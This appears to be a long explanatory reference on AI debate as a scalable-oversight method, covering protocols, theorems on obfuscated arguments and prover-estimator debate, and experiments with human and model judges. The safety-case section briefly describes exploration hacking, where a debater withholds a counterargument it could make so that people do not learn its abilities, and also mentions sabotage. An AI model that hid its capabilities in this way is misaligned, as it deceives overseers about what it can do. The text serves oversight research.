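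Suppose the study is sound, but three-quarters of raters misunderstand its design and call it flawed. A's estimate of ¾ is then correct by the theorem's standard, and B has nothing to object to. Zhang and colleagues point out that analyses of this kind treat human judgments as defining what is correct, whereas in their own model the person checking can make mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list wrong human judgments as an open problem. Their model contains no separate fact for the raters to be wrong about, so the raters' answers determine what is correct. The debaters' assent doesn't have this role, so A and B would be wrong if they agreed on ¾ when half of all raters would call the study flawed.

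### Proofs without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider it unrealistic to assume that two AI systems have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. They designed protocols in which a verifier questions a single system, the *prover*, with no opponent, as in consultancy.

No such protocol can work for every computation that uses an oracle. Chen and colleagues explain that if the result depends on every one of many unpredictable answers, the verifier has to check them all. The total of the 1,024 slips is one such result, since a single misread slip changes it. A verifier that read ten slips at random would have just under a 1 percent chance of reading slip 300.

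Random checks do work for a *robust* computation, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose that the question is whether deposits outnumber withdrawals, and that the count is not close. If 700 of the 1,024 slips are deposits, then misreading a tenth of the slips can't change the answer, so ε can be 0.1. One of the protocols works as follows:

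1. The prover commits to a complete list of questions and answers by sending a hash of it, and can't alter the list afterward.
2. The prover gives a cryptographic proof that these answers lead to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, here 20, and checks each one against the oracle, which in this case means reading the slip.

If at most a tenth of the answers are wrong, the result is still correct. If more than a tenth are wrong, the chance that 20 random checks miss all the errors is less than 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. With 60 checks, this bound falls to about 0.2 percent. The bounds don't depend on the total number of answers, but they hold only if the prover lacks the computing power to break the cryptography. Other protocols by Chen and colleagues work even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but they require more work from the verifier.

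Chen and colleagues argue that answers based on human judgment ought to be robust anyway, because people make mistakes, and a result that one mistake could overturn would mean little. They suggest making more tasks robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. This is reasonable for many surveys and reviews, but less so for contracts, which a single clause can ruin.

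They also give a protocol that doesn't need robustness and uses only one oracle query. It works if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials have the same value at only a few points, so a prover who commits to a wrong one will almost certainly fail a check at a random point. A database can be put into this form, but human judgment has no obvious structure of this kind.

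An opponent helps most when errors are rare, because an opponent who knows that slip 300 is wrong can send the judge straight to it. Random checks don't depend on anybody noticing the error, so they can reach steps that both debaters would have accepted. A judge could also check a few undisputed steps at random. This would probably expose widespread shared errors but would usually miss an isolated one.

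### What the agreed balance is worth

If the referee had added up the first 700 slips and got $2,000, the verdict against Bob would have been just as good without any agreement about that figure. When Alice and Bob agreed on $2,000 but had both misread slip 300, the verdict was wrong. Their agreement therefore matters as evidence that the figure is correct. The assumption that one of them is honest turns this evidence into a guarantee, as the assumption of perfect play does in the PSPACE theorem. Without such an assumption, the agreement is still evidence, but its strength depends on how often they make the same mistakes, which the theorems don't address.

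Assent also binds the debaters in these protocols. Once Alice and Bob have given the same balance for slip 512, Bob can't go back and dispute it after losing on slip 701. Without this rule, ten questions might not be enough, but the rule would also hold him to a wrong answer.

The referee therefore has three grounds for accepting $5,000. The rules of arithmetic determine how each slip should change the balance, the referee has checked one slip, and the referee has some reason to think that one party would have disputed any mistake in the others. The theorem proves that these grounds are sufficient together, but the referee needs evidence for the third from outside the exchange, for example from the parties' past record.

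The argument about functors lacks even the first part. An honest debater should accept the loosely worded step about left adjoints if it is read as mathematicians would read it, but object if it is read literally. In the theorems, a machine's instructions or human judgments determine the correct result of each step in advance. Nobody had done this for Alice and Bob, so even a judge who was certain of Alice's honesty would not know which claim she had accepted.

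## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

An honest debater may fail to object to a false step because he cannot check it. Bob's silence is therefore only strong evidence that an argument is correct if he would probably have found an error in it. Suppose one argument in ten contains an error and Bob never objects to a correct argument. If he finds nine errors in ten, his silence lowers the chance of an error from 10 percent to about 1 percent, but if he finds only one in a million, his silence barely changes it.

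### One false claim in a million

Suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two different large primes. Bob can show that she is wrong, because fast tests can reveal that a number isn't prime without finding its factors.

But Alice also has an argument that N is prime. If N had factors other than 1 and itself, at least one would be no larger than √N. So she divides the numbers from 2 to √N into a million intervals and claims of each one that it contains no factor of N. Of these million claims, 999,999 are true and one is false, because exactly one of N's two prime factors is smaller than √N.

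Bob knows that one of the claims is false, but he can't say which. If he could always pick the right interval, he could keep dividing it and picking again until he found the factor. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor numbers like this, and RSA encryption depends on that. Bob can only guess, so even if the judge could check any interval he named, his challenge would succeed once in a million tries. But each interval contains about 10³⁰² numbers, too many to check, so Alice would have to divide it again and Bob would have to guess again.

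Bob's failure to object to an interval is no evidence that it contains no factor, even though he is honest, wants to win and is as capable as Alice. Neither he nor Alice knows which claim is false.

### The debates of 2020

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe encountering this problem in debates between people. The debaters, who were project collaborators and paid contractors, argued about physics problems involving, for example, icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The project recruited judges online, and they were often careless at first. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

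Dishonest debaters gave evasive answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points. To stop this, Barnes and Christiano had both debaters state explicit claims and objections, and each round continued with one disputed claim. But a debater could still make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. In the argument about functors, for example, Bob could call left adjoints "unique" and choose between the strict and the loose sense depending on how Alice attacked him.

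Barnes and Christiano's remedy was *cross-examination*. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked. If the copy gives "unique" a definite meaning, Alice can attack that meaning. If its answer conflicts with what Bob says later, she can show the judge the inconsistency. For human debaters, who can't be copied, they proposed bringing in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement. Cross-examination helps settle what a debater has asserted or accepted, but it can't help anyone find a flaw that neither side can locate.

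With these rules in place, dishonest debaters could still win with what Barnes and Christiano call **obfuscated arguments**. These contain a false step that neither debater can feasibly locate, although both know that the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for constructing one in formal logic. Suppose Alice is defending a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

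1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, claim 2 is false, and if A is false, claim 1 is false. Exactly one of the claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which. Alice can then defend claim 1 by picking another uncertain statement, B, and claiming "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". If A is true, both of these are true, and if A is false, exactly one is false. She can split claim 2 in the same way. After 20 rounds she has 1,048,576 claims, only one of which is false.

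The physics debaters did something similar less formally. They chose sub-claims that sounded relevant and would help their case, but had about an even chance of being false if their answer was wrong. Barnes and Christiano thought this was possible for every physics problem they had studied.

Honest arguments could look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest arguments as trees, each less than half complete but already containing about 30 claims. A single error could undermine the whole argument, and the debaters' estimates for the final claims differed by at most about 4 percentage points (100 percent against 96 percent). The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident of a step to side with the honest debater. In both kinds of argument, one debater says that an error is unlikely and the other says that there must be one somewhere. The steps the judge checks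 are all correct in an honest argument and nearly all correct in a dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think Alice's argument about N would fool a judge in practice. Bob could explain that an error in a proof about a primality test is much easier to find than a factor of N, so a failure to find an error counts for more in his argument than in hers. But an expert in physics may have only a sense, built up over many problems, that one approach is cleaner than another, and can't easily pass that on to a judge.

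The evidence consists mainly of example arguments. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws in them and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. In 2025 Barnes wrote that the recipe might not work for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters might have done better by relying on independent lines of evidence. But even a few such examples show that an equally capable opponent's silence doesn't guarantee that an argument is sound.

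### Estimates in place of yes or no

If Bob may only accept or reject Alice's claim about each of the million intervals, he must either accept them all, which contradicts his denial that N is prime, or guess which to reject. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets him give probabilities instead. He can say that each interval has a 0.999999 chance of containing no factor, and that the chance of all of them containing no factor is zero. These estimates are consistent and express exactly what he knows.

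In their protocol, Alice is the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability of each answer. Alice gets a small bonus, which is larger on average the more probable Bob thinks her answer is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
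4. If Bob's new estimates imply a different probability for the current claim from the one he gave before, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the change and loses if she predicted the opposite.
5. Alice chooses a sub-claim, which becomes the current claim, and they return to step 2. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Bob has given a claim a probability of 0.9 and Alice says this is too high. If his estimates for the sub-claims imply only 0.6, she gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by a weight that grows each round, and Bob loses the same amount. If she had said 0.9 was too low, she would have lost that amount and Bob would have gained it.

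Suppose Alice picks one of the million intervals, says that 0.999999 is too low, and has a human check the interval. In 999,999 cases out of a million she gains 0.000001, and in the remaining case she loses 0.999999. Her average gain is zero, as it would be if she said the estimate was too high. She can profit only if she has some idea where the factor is. In earlier protocols, Bob lost if he couldn't find the flaw, whereas here Alice has to find a flaw in his estimates.

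### What the guarantee covers

The same scoring can hurt Alice when she is right. Suppose N is prime and Bob falsely claims it isn't. He can again give each interval a 0.999999 probability of being free of factors. This time they all are, so whichever interval Alice chooses, Bob's estimate is off by only 0.000001 and she gains almost nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover's argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold however the errors are correlated.

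Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and 200 out of 300 do. At least 50 of these would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong ones is at most two. The chance that 50 or more are wrong is then at most 2/50, or 4 percent, so ρ is 4. Alice's argument about N holds only if all of its million claims are true, so its ρ is a million.

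With stability defined in this way, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate with *d* rounds of decomposition:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average reward to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation.

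With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256. If she answers only half the questions correctly, she earns at most about 1/512. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so Alice can't gain from a false answer by making her argument fragile.

These results hold on average over many questions, and they show only that a suitable strategy for Bob exists. The proof constructs it by adjusting his estimates until Alice can't distinguish them from the truth, but each adjustment requires the true answers, so nobody could do this in practice. The bound on the size of Bob's strategy also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims, so Alice would have to reach a million intervals by repeated halving instead of all at once.

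Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. Irving explained, in a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the protocol, that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to spot errors in Bob's estimates that he can't avoid.

The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and helped correct it in the July 2026 revision described here.

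### Whether this solves the original problem

Barnes admired the proof but thought the paper's title was "a bit misleading". In the same discussion, she said she had always regarded obfuscated arguments as a problem of completeness, where the difficulty was telling long honest arguments from dishonest ones. She didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. Jacob Pfau, of the UK AI Security Institute, suggested that people who hadn't realized the problem affected only completeness should find the result significant.

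Barnes is right about the original problem. A judge who rejects every argument never accepts a false claim, so soundness alone is easy to achieve. The protocol does better because it accepts stable arguments, but it doesn't accept true claims that Alice can support only with fragile ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they haven't resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. An ordinary mathematical proof is fragile because every step has to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use estimates for the rest.

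*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) made the trade-off more explicit. In its protocol, Alice assigns an answer to each sub-claim. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to errors, and she then loses if its sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

Suppose Alice argues that a claim is true because a majority of papers, 66 of 99, support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, and Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding a wrong one by picking at random. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single error could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can object to the 50-paper argument without knowing whether any of the papers is wrong.

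With a limit of ρ on sensitivity and *d* levels of sub-claims, a false answer loses a debate with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. This guarantee holds for each question separately, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. For ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the probability is at least 1/64, so a false answer would have less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 300 debates. Checking every final claim in a three-level argument with 99 sub-claims at each step would take 970,299 human judgments.

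Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. Verifying an argument that holds only if a million separate claims are all true would take on the order of a million judgments, even with an honest Bob helping the judge. Under that assumption, better rules for debate can't make fragile arguments much easier to verify. But the proof's total includes Bob's requests for human judgments as well as the judge's, and it leaves out anything he might already know. Barnes still hopes for a protocol that can recognize when the debaters understand an argument well enough to find a flaw if it had one. In those cases, Bob's silence would again be good evidence that the argument is sound.

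### Training small models on the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether models learn to play prover-estimator debate as the theory predicts. Two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about 1 billion parameters, acted as prover and estimator and debated multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final sub-claims in place of people.

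Guan and Hou trained the estimator and the prover for up to 100 iterations. They updated the estimator every iteration using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between its probability and the correct answer. A perfect estimator scores 0, and one that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25. They updated the prover every fifth iteration, rewarding it for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers.

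Neither model learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also showed no clear improvement. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimates stayed close to 0.5.

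Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives don't guarantee that models will learn the intended behavior, and that insufficient scale doesn't fully explain why their models failed to learn it. Their experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. All three models were small, and Guan and Hou list scale among the study's limitations. A prover that can't write relevant sub-claims can't debate as the protocol requires, so its failure doesn't show what a capable prover would learn. They also kept the debates short and didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they didn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

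### What a safety case needs from debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Marie Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) drafted one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They imagine a company using an AI agent for its own AI research. The agent works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research paper, and the company then resets the data center.

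The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
- When they play that well, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate from rising during use.
- Mistakes at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim limits the argument to low-stakes uses, where serious harm would take many bad actions. For example, if sabotaging a project took 20 bad actions, an agent that took 1,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1 percent would make only one mistake on average. The argument doesn't cover a system that could cause a disaster with one action.

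To support the second claim, UK AISI compares debate with an imaginary process that expands every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge consider each branch. The safety case needs a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process. Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to that proof, because the full process would expose their flaws but two debaters with limited computing power might not. UK AISI relies on prover-estimator debate to address this problem, but leaves the evidence for stability blank. The safety case also needs evidence that human judgments are good enough and that the full process would usually reach the truth.

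Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination. A prover could therefore give a term one meaning in one sub-claim and another elsewhere, and a judge who saw only the final sub-claims might not notice. UK AISI hopes a later protocol will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

The first claim could fail if a debater avoids trying strategies that training would reward, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. For instance, a model that could make a good counterargument might never do so, to keep people from learning about it. One proposed check is to train Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the models weren't exploration hacking, but UK AISI doesn't yet know how to rule the problem out.

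## What a judge gains without following every step

An argument can be free of hidden flaws and still be too hard for the judge to follow. Alice and Bob understand all four steps of the argument about functors, but the judge sees only why step 4 follows from the other three. The judge's treatment of the undisputed steps determines how much of the debaters' justification the judge can take over.

### Three kinds of judge

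A **following judge** understands every step and accepts it for the same reasons the debaters do. To follow the argument about functors, a judge would have to learn enough category theory to see why left adjoints are unique. That judge would then have the same grounds for the conclusion as Alice and Bob, and wouldn't need their agreement.

A **refereeing judge** enforces the rules and checks only the disputed step. The judge can then name a winner, but knows only that step 4 is true if the first three steps are.

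A **trusting judge** treats the debaters' agreement as testimony. Alice and Bob know the subject and both accept steps 1 to 3, so this judge concludes those steps are probably true.

A judge who referees only the disputed step but goes on to believe the conclusion also has to accept steps 1 to 3. Usually the only reason to accept them is that the debaters agree on them, so the judge is trusting the debaters about those steps.

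### Ten steps at 95 percent

A weaker judge makes mistakes, and each step it checks is another chance to make one. Suppose an argument has ten steps and the judge has a 95 percent chance of being right about each one, independently of the others. The chance of being right about all ten is about 60 percent. If the debaters dispute only one step and the judge checks only that one, the chance rises to 95 percent, provided the nine agreed steps are true.

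Let *r* be the chance that a step is true when both debaters accept it. If errors in different steps are independent, the judge makes no mistakes with probability 0.95 × *r*⁹.

| Chance that an agreed step is true | Chance that all nine are true | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 99% | 91% | 87% |
| 95% | 63% | 60% |
| 90% | 39% | 37% |

The judge gains from skipping the agreed steps only if the debaters' agreement is more reliable than the judge's own checking. If the agreement is 95 percent reliable, the two methods do equally well, and if it is less reliable, the judge would do better to check every step.

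A judge may also think an agreed step is false. Suppose that 1 agreed step in 100 is false and that the judge misjudges 1 step in 20. Out of 10,000 agreed steps, 100 are false, and the judge rejects 95 of them. The judge also rejects 495 of the 9,900 true ones, so only 95 of the 590 rejected steps, or 16 percent, are false. The judge should therefore usually side with the debaters, but a step that looks wrong is 16 times as likely to be false as an average one, so it is worth asking about.

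### What testimony passes on

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that deferring in this way is often rational. Suppose an expert has evidence for a claim, and a layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for it. Hardwig thinks the layperson's belief is then rational, even if the layperson could never collect, assess or understand the evidence. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, since nobody can check more than a little of what a complex society knows.

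But Hardwig denies that the layperson has evidence for the claim, as opposed to evidence that the expert "knows what he's talking about". His reasons are that the case for the claim gets no stronger when the layperson hears about the expert's evidence, and that a chain of people who trust one another has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

Critics reply that testimony is evidence like any other. If a mechanic who is nearly always right tells a driver that the brakes are worn, the driver should become more confident that they are. This seems correct, but Hardwig is right that the driver's new belief adds nothing to the mechanic's case. Likewise, if Bob accepts Alice's step in a debate only because she is usually right, his assent adds nothing to hers, and a judge who counts them as two expert opinions overstates the evidence.

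A judge who trusts the debaters also needs a reason to think they are reliable. Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker's word can justify a belief by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), reductionists deny that testimony has authority of its own, so its reliability needs support from other sources, such as perception, memory and inference. Whichever side is right about ordinary conversation, a judge of AI debaters would be wise to ask for their record on questions with known answers.

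Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome. Every debater has such a stake, but Alice's gives her a reason to reject Bob's steps, which makes her concessions more credible. Hardwig also grants that when experts disagree, a layperson must either suspend belief or choose nonrationally. Debate offers a third option, because the experts can narrow their disagreement to a step the layperson can check. The layperson still depends on the experts for the steps that neither expert disputes.

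Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then went through more than 2 million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig sees two ways to describe their knowledge. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows the result and each member should say "we know" instead of "I know".

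The judge of the argument about functors is in a similar position. If the first three steps are true and Alice and Bob know it, then on Hardwig's second description the three of them together know that the free functor is unique. But unlike Alice, the judge couldn't answer an objection to step 3 or say whether the argument would work for another kind of functor.

### A proof that nobody can read through

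In Hardwig's examples, somebody has examined each piece of evidence. A harder case is the four color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026) explains that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to calculations on 1,834 configurations, which they left to a computer. Haken soon presented the proof to a full room at Yale, according to *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), but nobody there could have checked the computer's part by hand.

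Mathematicians call a proof *surveyable* if a person can read and check it. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in a 1979 essay (reprinted in Tymoczko 1986) that Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem has a gap, which they filled with "a well-thought-out experiment". On his view, people who accept the theorem rely partly on evidence that the computer worked properly, much as a physicist relies on an instrument.

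One can reasonably object that this confuses a proof with people's access to it. If every calculation is correct, the theorem follows from the axioms whether or not anyone can read the calculations. But that doesn't give a reader the proof's justification. The reader still has the part that Appel and Haken wrote out and good reason to trust a machine for the rest.

A trusting judge is in the same situation. The judge gets good reason to believe that a justification exists, and perhaps enough to act on, but doesn't inherit the justification itself. Some early critics also complained that the four color proof lacked structure and elegance, according to *Proofs Versus Experiments*. A proof can convince people without showing them why the theorem is true, and a judge can likewise accept a verdict on trust without seeing why it is correct.

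The computer's result is in one way better evidence than the agreement of two debaters. Other people can write their own programs to repeat the calculation, and Georges Gonthier later put the whole proof into a form that a general-purpose proof checker could verify. A judge can repeat a debate too, but if both debaters are copies of the same model, they may well accept the same false step again.

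### Judges who saw one step each

A refereeing judge must be able to check a single step, often without understanding the rest of the argument. William Saunders and colleagues at the research organization Ought (2020) tested whether people can do this. In their method, *factored evaluation*, each judge sees one step of an argument, and a fixed rule combines the judgments into a verdict.

The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true, or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Some participants judged whether the subclaims established the main claim, and others judged whether the quotations established a subclaim. At least four people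 rated each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

Participants who saw only the claims did no better than chance, giving true and false ones the same median probability of 50 percent. With full arguments, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. If judges had an independent 80 percent chance of accepting each step of a true four-step argument, they would accept all four steps 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴), which is close to the 10 in 24 observed. The figure of 95 percent per step may therefore be optimistic, even for film reviews.

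These results also depended heavily on how Ought combined the ratings, and Ought chose the settings for this after seeing the data. Under a more ordinary rule, only 60 percent of the claims the method accepted were true. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned toward accepting steps, including false ones.

The mistakes show why an objector's silence can mislead. According to one false claim, a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually glad that the film's artistic treatment of history had spread. The subclaims didn't cover this difference, and judges missed it. The second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and none stated what was missing. A judge who took the lack of a direct objection as the expert's assent would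 have been wrong about both the expert and the claim.

### Accepting a claim on passed checks

Ought's judges could not know how often their checks would catch a false step. In Zhang and colleagues' proposed model, each application has to supply this information. A person questions one LLM about a fixed claim and keeps a running score that starts at 1.

1. Before each check, the person fixes *q*, an upper limit on the chance that a false claim would pass the check if the person carried it out correctly.
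2. The person also needs *c*, a lower limit on the chance of carrying the check out correctly.
3. Together these limit the chance that a false claim passes in practice to 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).
4. If the check passes, the person divides the score by this number. If it fails, the person rejects the claim.
5. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. If the allowed number of rounds runs out first, the person rejects it.

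With δ at 5 percent, the score has to reach 20. When a claim is false, each check either raises the score or ends the review, and these outcomes balance so that the average score never rises. Because the score starts at 1, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. This limit holds whatever answers the LLM gives, even if it adapts them to earlier questions.

The conference schedule from the start of this reference shows how demanding the standard can be. Ten sessions give 100 requirements, 10 for availability and 90 for conflicts between pairs of sessions. If one requirement fails, a random check finds it only 1 percent of the time, so *q* is 0.99. An organizer who does 90 percent of checks correctly can divide the score by 0.991 each time a check passes, and needs 332 passed checks to reach a score of 20. With a budget of 20 checks, the score reaches only about 1.2. The organizer would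 do better to check all 100 requirements once.

Other tasks allow stronger checks. A person can test whether a table of numbers C is the product of two other tables, A and B, by picking a random column *t* of zeros and ones and comparing A(B*t*) with C*t*. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. In an example with assumed rates of human error, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such checks limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for multiplying the tables in full. The full calculation would expose any error if done perfectly, but it is longer and easier to get wrong.

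Agreement does not affect the score. The organizer can ask the LLM to explain an entry, and the answer may help them decide what to look at next, but only a passed check counts as evidence. However, each application has to justify *q* and *c*, and Zhang and colleagues have not measured *c* for real people. For many questions put to an AI system, nobody has a complete list of requirements to sample from.

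They also ran simulations in which one model questioned another freely, without such checks. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 101 of 151 correct first answers from a stronger model without revision, but only 7 of 47 wrong ones. Its acceptance was no evidence of correctness on a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, where it accepted 25 percent of the correct answers and 32 percent of the wrong ones. This may be because it couldn't check the harder claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

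### Trust during training

A judge's verdicts also train the debaters, and a verdict that is reasonable as a belief can still be useless as feedback. Abram Demski, who wrote *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, has argued that this happens when judges simply rule for whichever side seems more likely to be right.

Demski imagines a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. Two AI systems argue about the sum of a long list. The first says it is 92. The second says it is 91, because the first half adds up to 50 and the second half to 41. The judge can confirm that 50 + 41 = 91 but can't check either half. If the judge doesn't trust the debaters, these figures are unsupported claims too, so the second system gains nothing by giving them. If the judge does trust them, the first system has the advantage, because it answers first and can choose the right answer. The judge will believe it without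 an explanation, and an explanation would only give its opponent something to attack. Even if the second system exposes a false statement by the first, the judge may reasonably dismiss it as an unimportant slip.

Paul Christiano, one of the designers of the 2018 protocol, replied that if nobody challenges a statement and there is time for N more moves, the judge should instead assume that the speaker could have defended it in a debate of N moves. Under this rule, a debater who gives reasons beats one who doesn't, and the opponent can win by challenging false reasons. Christiano acknowledged that the assumption is false early in training. Even at the end of training, silence shows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge, and he considered it an open research question how much a judge can infer from this.

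His reply answers the complaint about incentives, because during training a judge can reward debaters as if unchallenged statements were defensible without believing those statements. If training works, an opponent's silence may later become good evidence that a statement is defensible. A judge who trusts the debaters from the start removes the pressure that was supposed to make them trustworthy.

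In Demski's proposed alternative game, a debater may concede. Rohin Shah pointed out that the judge then has to take on faith that no better rebuttal exists. The judge again relies on testimony, this time about the debater's search for objections.

Another proposal replaces the judge's opinion with a calculation. *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, by Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, describes ArgRank, which scores debaters by how their statements relate to one another. A language model rates each pair of statements from 0, if one contradicts the other, to 1, if one supports the other. PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, then gives a statement a high score if other high-scoring statements support it. Bricman and colleagues used these scores to train a model, DebateGPT, by having it debate itself.

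ArgRank works without anyone following the argument, but it rewards agreement directly. An opponent's support can raise a statement's score in ArgRank, whereas conceding a statement doesn't change its status in the dialogues Modgil describes. Bricman and colleagues recognize that a set of beliefs can be coherent and still not match the world. If Alice and Bob both misread a withdrawal as a deposit, the balances they report afterward will support one another, and the shared error could raise both debaters' scores.

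## Experiments in which debaters may change sides and agree

In the debate about vacations, Alice must keep defending Alaska even if Bob's case for Bali makes her wish she had said Hawaii. In that case she has found a better answer than either of the two on offer, but the rules count this as a win for Bob and Bali. Soon after Irving and colleagues published their protocol in 2018, a critic called this a critical deficiency, arguing that debate can pick winners and discourage lying but can't move toward better answers.

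The critic preferred an alternative he called dialectic. A single system states a thesis, gives reasons for it up to some limit, and then does the same for its negation. It then looks for a synthesis that all these reasons support better than they support the thesis or its negation, and repeats the process with the synthesis as the new thesis. Socrates needed a partner's agreement at every step, but this system works alone, so nobody gives assent or gains by finding fault. The critic offered no experiments and had no general way to ensure that the process would settle on an answer.

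*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, describes a protocol that keeps both debaters but lets either one adopt the other's answer.

### Disagreement Resolution

Jiang and colleagues had pairs of models answer hard multiple-choice questions separately. They kept 620 cases in which the two disagreed and exactly one was right. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, SuperGPQA, which covers 285 disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Each exchange went as follows:

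1. Each adviser reads the other's answer and reasoning and lists every conflict between them, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. This step is meant to find the crux.
2. For each conflict, it records which side has the stronger argument.
3. It keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. If the two answers now match, the exchange ends. Otherwise the advisers repeat these steps, for up to five turns.
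5. A weaker judge, which has taken no part so far, gives the final answer. It may overrule the advisers even if they agree.

The protocol Jiang and colleagues define doesn't let an adviser move to a third answer. Alice could come around to Bali, for example, but not to Hawaii.

An exchange can end in three ways. In a *truth consensus*, both advisers accept the right answer. In an *agreement trap*, both accept the wrong one. In a *disagreement collapse*, they still disagree after the last turn.

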